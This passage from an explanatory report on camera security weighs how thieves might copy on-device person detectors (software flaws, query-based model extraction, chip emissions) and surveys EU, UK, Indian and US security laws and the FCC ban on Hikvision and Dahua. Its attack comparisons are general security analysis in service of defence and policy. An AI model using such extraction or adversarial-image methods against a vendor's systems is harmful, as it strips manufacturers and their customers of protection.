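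### Which attack a thief would choose

A sensible attacker would first look for an unencrypted model file, then for a software flaw that exposes the decrypted model. Either gives the exact weights immediately, and cameras have had many software flaws. If the TEE holds up, the next best option is to query the model and train a copy on its outputs. This requires a camera, a large collection of images and ordinary training hardware, and the copy can be good enough to sell or to use for designing adversarial images. An Edge TPU could process 15 million queries in about ten and a half hours, whereas collecting 15 million traces in the *BarraCUDA* experiment took ten days and yielded part of a network.

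Measuring a chip's emissions makes more sense for a well-funded laboratory that wants something the model's outputs don't reveal. *TPUXtract* is already practical for finding an unusual network's structure, though many manufacturers start from public designs that a thief can guess. A competitor who wants the weights would usually do better to spend the money on training a public detector. That could change if someone recovers a complete 8-bit detector from a camera's accelerator, so manufacturers that use such chips shouldn't treat the poor 16-bit results as protection.

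## Laws that require secure cameras

On July 8, 2025, the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to manufacturers, reported a flaw in an indoor home camera to its maker, Lorex. Zero Day Initiative's *Lorex 2K Indoor Wi-Fi Security Camera CDeviceOperator Format String Remote Code Execution* (2026) records reminders in September and March, then a reply from Lorex in June 2026 saying it was working on a fix. The Zero Day Initiative published the flaw on July 8, 2026, with no fix available.

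The flaw is serious because it lets anyone on the same network gain root access without logging in. The camera's main program uses text from a network request as a template for formatting other text, and such a template can contain codes that make the program read or write memory. The advisory's only suggestion for owners is to restrict interaction with the camera.

No general US law sets a deadline for fixing such a flaw. A European Union law requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay", but most of it does not apply until December 2027.

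### What the Cyber Resilience Act demands

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, including networked cameras. It also covers any cloud service that a camera needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the service or had it designed. Meari's message broker and Dahua's relay would probably qualify. An importer or distributor that sells a camera under its own name has the same duties as a manufacturer, so the brands that sell Meari's baby monitors would themselves be responsible for the monitors' security.

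Many of the requirements address mistakes described in earlier sections.

| Requirement | A case it addresses |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable flaws when sold | The Wansview Q5's web server, with a flaw cataloged since 2002 |
| Secure default settings | The factory passwords that Mirai used |
| Protection of programs and settings against changes the user has not authorized | The V380 Pro, which ran unsigned scripts from a memory card |
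| Protection of stored data, for example by encryption | The Flock camera, which stored a key next to the footage |
| Automatic security updates, on by default where applicable | Dahua cameras that still lacked a 2021 fix in 2026 |
| A list of the main software components | The Wansview Q5 again, whose maker had overlooked an old component |

These requirements do not all apply to every camera. Each manufacturer assesses the risks of its own product and decides which ones apply, but it must justify leaving any out. It must give the component list to the authorities on request but does not have to give it to buyers, so they may still have no way to find out that their camera contains AjCloud's software.

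Manufacturers must provide free security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each update must remain available for at least ten years. Five years of updates would not be enough for a camera that is normally used for ten, and the manufacturer would have to explain why it chose so short a period.

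Most of the act applies from December 11, 2027. It covers cameras that manufacturers put on the market before then only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. The hundreds of millions of cameras already installed will therefore stay outside most of the rules until their owners replace them.

### Who checks, and what a violation costs

By default, manufacturers check their own products. The European Union has a stricter procedure for "important" products, which include security cameras and baby monitors. Their manufacturers may still do the check themselves if they fully apply an approved European standard or certification scheme. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the design or the company's quality system.

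*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) limits this category to products that protect consumers in a residential setting. A doorbell camera falls under the stricter procedure, while a camera built for streets, shops or factories normally does not. This division is odd, since intelligence services have been more interested in cameras on streets and at border crossings than in cameras in living rooms. All these cameras must meet the same technical requirements, but the manufacturer of a street camera can always certify its own product.

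National authorities check products after they go on sale. They can demand documents, order a recall and buy cameras under a false identity to test them. Companies that violate the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €600 million. An order to withdraw a popular camera might threaten a company like TP-Link more than the fine.

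The act might have sped up Lorex's fix, depending on how the authorities interpret "without delay". The act doesn't specify a number of days, but a year would be hard to defend. TP-Link's fixes for the Tapo Wi-Fi setup flaw, which took 3.5 to 11.5 months depending on the model, are a more realistic test of the limit.

### The reporting duty since September 2026

One part of the act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines:

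- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, or, for an incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification

The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform. It goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which forwards it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is sold. In exceptional circumstances the national team may delay forwarding it, for example because details of an unfixed flaw would be dangerous if they leaked.

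The reporting duty also covers cameras sold before December 2027. A manufacturer therefore has to report attacks that exploit a flaw in an eight-year-old camera, although the act doesn't oblige it to fix the flaw. The duty doesn't apply to a flaw like Lorex's unless someone exploits it, and the Zero Day Initiative's advisory mentions no attacks. The act requires manufacturers to publish details of unexploited flaws only once they have released a fix.

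The platform opened on time. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, it accepts only mandatory reports so far, and ENISA has postponed voluntary ones without setting a date. Researchers who find a flaw can't use it yet. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* notes an upgrade on October 20 but gives no figures for reports received, so there is no public measure of how well manufacturers are complying. The European Commission has until September 2028 to assess how well the platform works.

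### Britain, the EU's radio rules and India

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 29, 2024. It requires every password to be unique to the device or chosen by the user. Manufacturers may not assign passwords in sequence or derive them from public information. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one. Fines go up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

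The password rule would have made Mirai's list of factory logins nearly useless against new devices, but it doesn't stop an installer from reusing one password, as one apparently did in Ukraine. California has had a similar rule since 2020. It also lets a manufacturer use a shared password if the owner has to replace it before first use.

In the EU, cybersecurity rules for wireless equipment have been in force since August 1, 2025, under the Radio Equipment Directive. Internet-connected wireless devices must not harm the network and must protect personal data. The rules don't cover cameras that connect only by cable, which include many professional models. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover those once it applies. Manufacturers can show that they comply with the wireless rules by following a European standard, EN 18031. The Commission restricted this option, so a manufacturer that lets users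 skip setting a password needs an independent examination instead.

India has the strictest testing requirements. Since April 9, 2025, manufacturers have needed a report from a government-recognized laboratory to sell CCTV cameras there. The government's list of essential requirements covers hardware, software and the manufacturer's supply chain. It is far more technical than the European laws, with separate items for debug ports, keys shared between devices and dangerous programming functions.

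### Signed updates, secure boot and the on-device model

Of these rules, only India's explicitly requires signed updates and secure boot. Under its list, the laboratory checks that the camera verifies the signature of its start-up software, accepts only signed firmware updates and blocks downgrades to older versions.

| Rule | Signed updates | Secure boot | On-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Implied | Implied | Arguably, as data |
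| EU radio equipment rules | One of several options in the standard | Not named | Not named |
| Britain's 2024 rules | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| India's CCTV rule | Required | Required | Indirectly |
| US restrictions on named makers | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Not named | Not named | Named in general terms |

The European Union deliberately wrote the Cyber Resilience Act without naming technologies. The act requires "mechanisms to securely distribute updates" and protection of programs against unauthorized changes, and manufacturers would struggle to do either without digital signatures. The EU won't need to amend the act when today's signature methods become unsafe, as it might if the act listed specific technologies. But the act leaves room for argument about whether a cheap camera's risks justify secure boot, whereas an Indian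 laboratory can test for it.

The act requires protection against changes "not authorised by the user", which is also relevant to the dispute over who may replace a camera's firmware. A camera that accepts its owner's signing key would fit that wording at least as well as one that accepts only the manufacturer's key.

None of these rules requires manufacturers to encrypt the neural network. The Cyber Resilience Act protects the confidentiality of data, "personal or other", and the weights are data. But a manufacturer's risk assessment could reasonably find that copying a person detector as ordinary as Wyze's poses no danger to customers. The act applies more clearly to tampering with the detector's settings, such as raising the alert threshold or relabeling a person as a package, because its protection against unauthorized changes covers "configuration" as well as programs. India's list includes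 a check that the manufacturer has enabled the chip's intellectual property protections, which could include encryption of the model.

### The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closest to dealing with attacks on the model. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change how they work. Where appropriate, developers have to guard against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks", which can include model extraction. The second category would include the printed dog that partly hid a person from the Wyze detector.

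Few cameras fall into the high-risk category, though. A system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list is high-risk, but a home camera that detects a person without identifying them generally is not, and license plates are not biometric data. The detectors that researchers copied from Wyze and Flock would therefore probably fall outside Article 15 even if both companies sold them in Europe.

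The duty is also not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses that the act lists, such as face recognition, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

If a home security camera is also a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, the manufacturer can't use that act's self-assessment to avoid an independent examination that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin nine days after the AI Act's first rules for high-risk systems.

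### The US ban and the US label

The United States restricts manufacturers by name. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before they go on sale, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that Congress or a national security agency has judged an unacceptable risk. Hikvision and Dahua cameras have been on it since March 2021. The FCC stopped authorizing new models in November 2022 but let the companies keep selling models it had already approved.

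In June 2026, the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) also banned importing and marketing older models. For Hikvision and Dahua, the ban applies only to cameras meant for public safety, government buildings or other national security purposes. A court threw out the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure in 2024, so the ban will cover the two companies' cameras for monitoring such sites only once the FCC has written a new definition. Shops and households can still buy older Hikvision and Dahua models, and everyone may keep using the cameras they have.

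The ban is thus much narrower than some of its supporters suggest. The FCC's notice limits the listed firms' authorizations without revoking them, whereas FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the ban revokes them and covers virtually all of the firms' equipment. Hikvision is challenging the FCC's power to impose even these limits. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reports that the D.C. Circuit judges seemed unpersuaded by the company at an October hearing.

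For other makers' cameras, the federal government relies mainly on a voluntary label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, and on action after a breach, as in the Verkada case. The FCC created the label in March 2024 for wireless consumer products, so it wouldn't cover most office or street cameras. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the program, withdrew while the FCC was investigating the company's ties to China. In April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as the replacement and was still working to finalize the program (FCC, 2026).

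### Banning makers or testing every camera

The case for banning manufacturers rests on what a government might force them to do. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) notes that analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence. A laboratory can't test for this risk because it examines one version of the firmware, and the manufacturer can send a different one the next day. Secure boot would accept the new version because its signature would be genuine, and automatic updates, which the EU wants on by default, would install it quickly. The manufacturer also runs the cloud relay.

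The FCC adds that older models are often functionally identical to the newer ones it has already banned, an argument it takes from FDD. It also notes that nobody who commented on the proposal disputed the security concerns. That lack of dispute means less than it seems to, because the FCC had told its staff to give particular weight to Congress's existing judgment, and the notice relies on that judgment, not on tests of the cameras.

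Opponents of the ban mostly described what it would cost them. One installer reported having $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and no income from any other brand. A distributor had $200,000 of inventory and got 20 percent of its revenue from Hikvision. Twenty-two comments used the same template. The FCC replied that other suppliers were available and that lost sales did not outweigh national security.

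Actual break-ins are the better evidence that every product should be tested. CameraSwarm's operator got into Dahua cameras with guessed passwords and a flaw that had been fixable for five years, and the Iran-linked groups tried old flaws in Hikvision and Dahua equipment that already had patches. None of this required the manufacturers' help. American companies have made comparable mistakes, which a ban on Chinese makers would not have prevented. Verkada left an administrator login on an exposed server, and Flock put live cameras on the internet without a password.

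A ban by name is also hard to apply to a product built from other companies' parts. CameraSwarm's target list included Lorex and Amcrest cameras that use Dahua's cloud. The FCC has started taking steps to weed out equipment containing prohibited components, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

Suspicion of foreign ties can even delay testing. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told critics of UL Solutions that the company has laboratories around the world and that the government could require it to test only outside China. The FCC could have imposed that condition and kept UL Solutions as the label's lead administrator. Instead, more than two years after creating the label, the FCC was still preparing to launch it.

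Testing should be the first priority, because ordinary mistakes account for nearly all the documented takeovers. But a manufacturer working secretly with a government would leave few traces, so a country could still reasonably decide to ban some cameras, for example at military bases. In the European Union, every camera has to meet the same technical requirements, but member states may also restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons, and authorities can withdraw even a compliant camera that poses a significant risk. In the United States, police departments can't buy new Hikvision cameras, but no federal law requires security testing of the cameras they buy instead.
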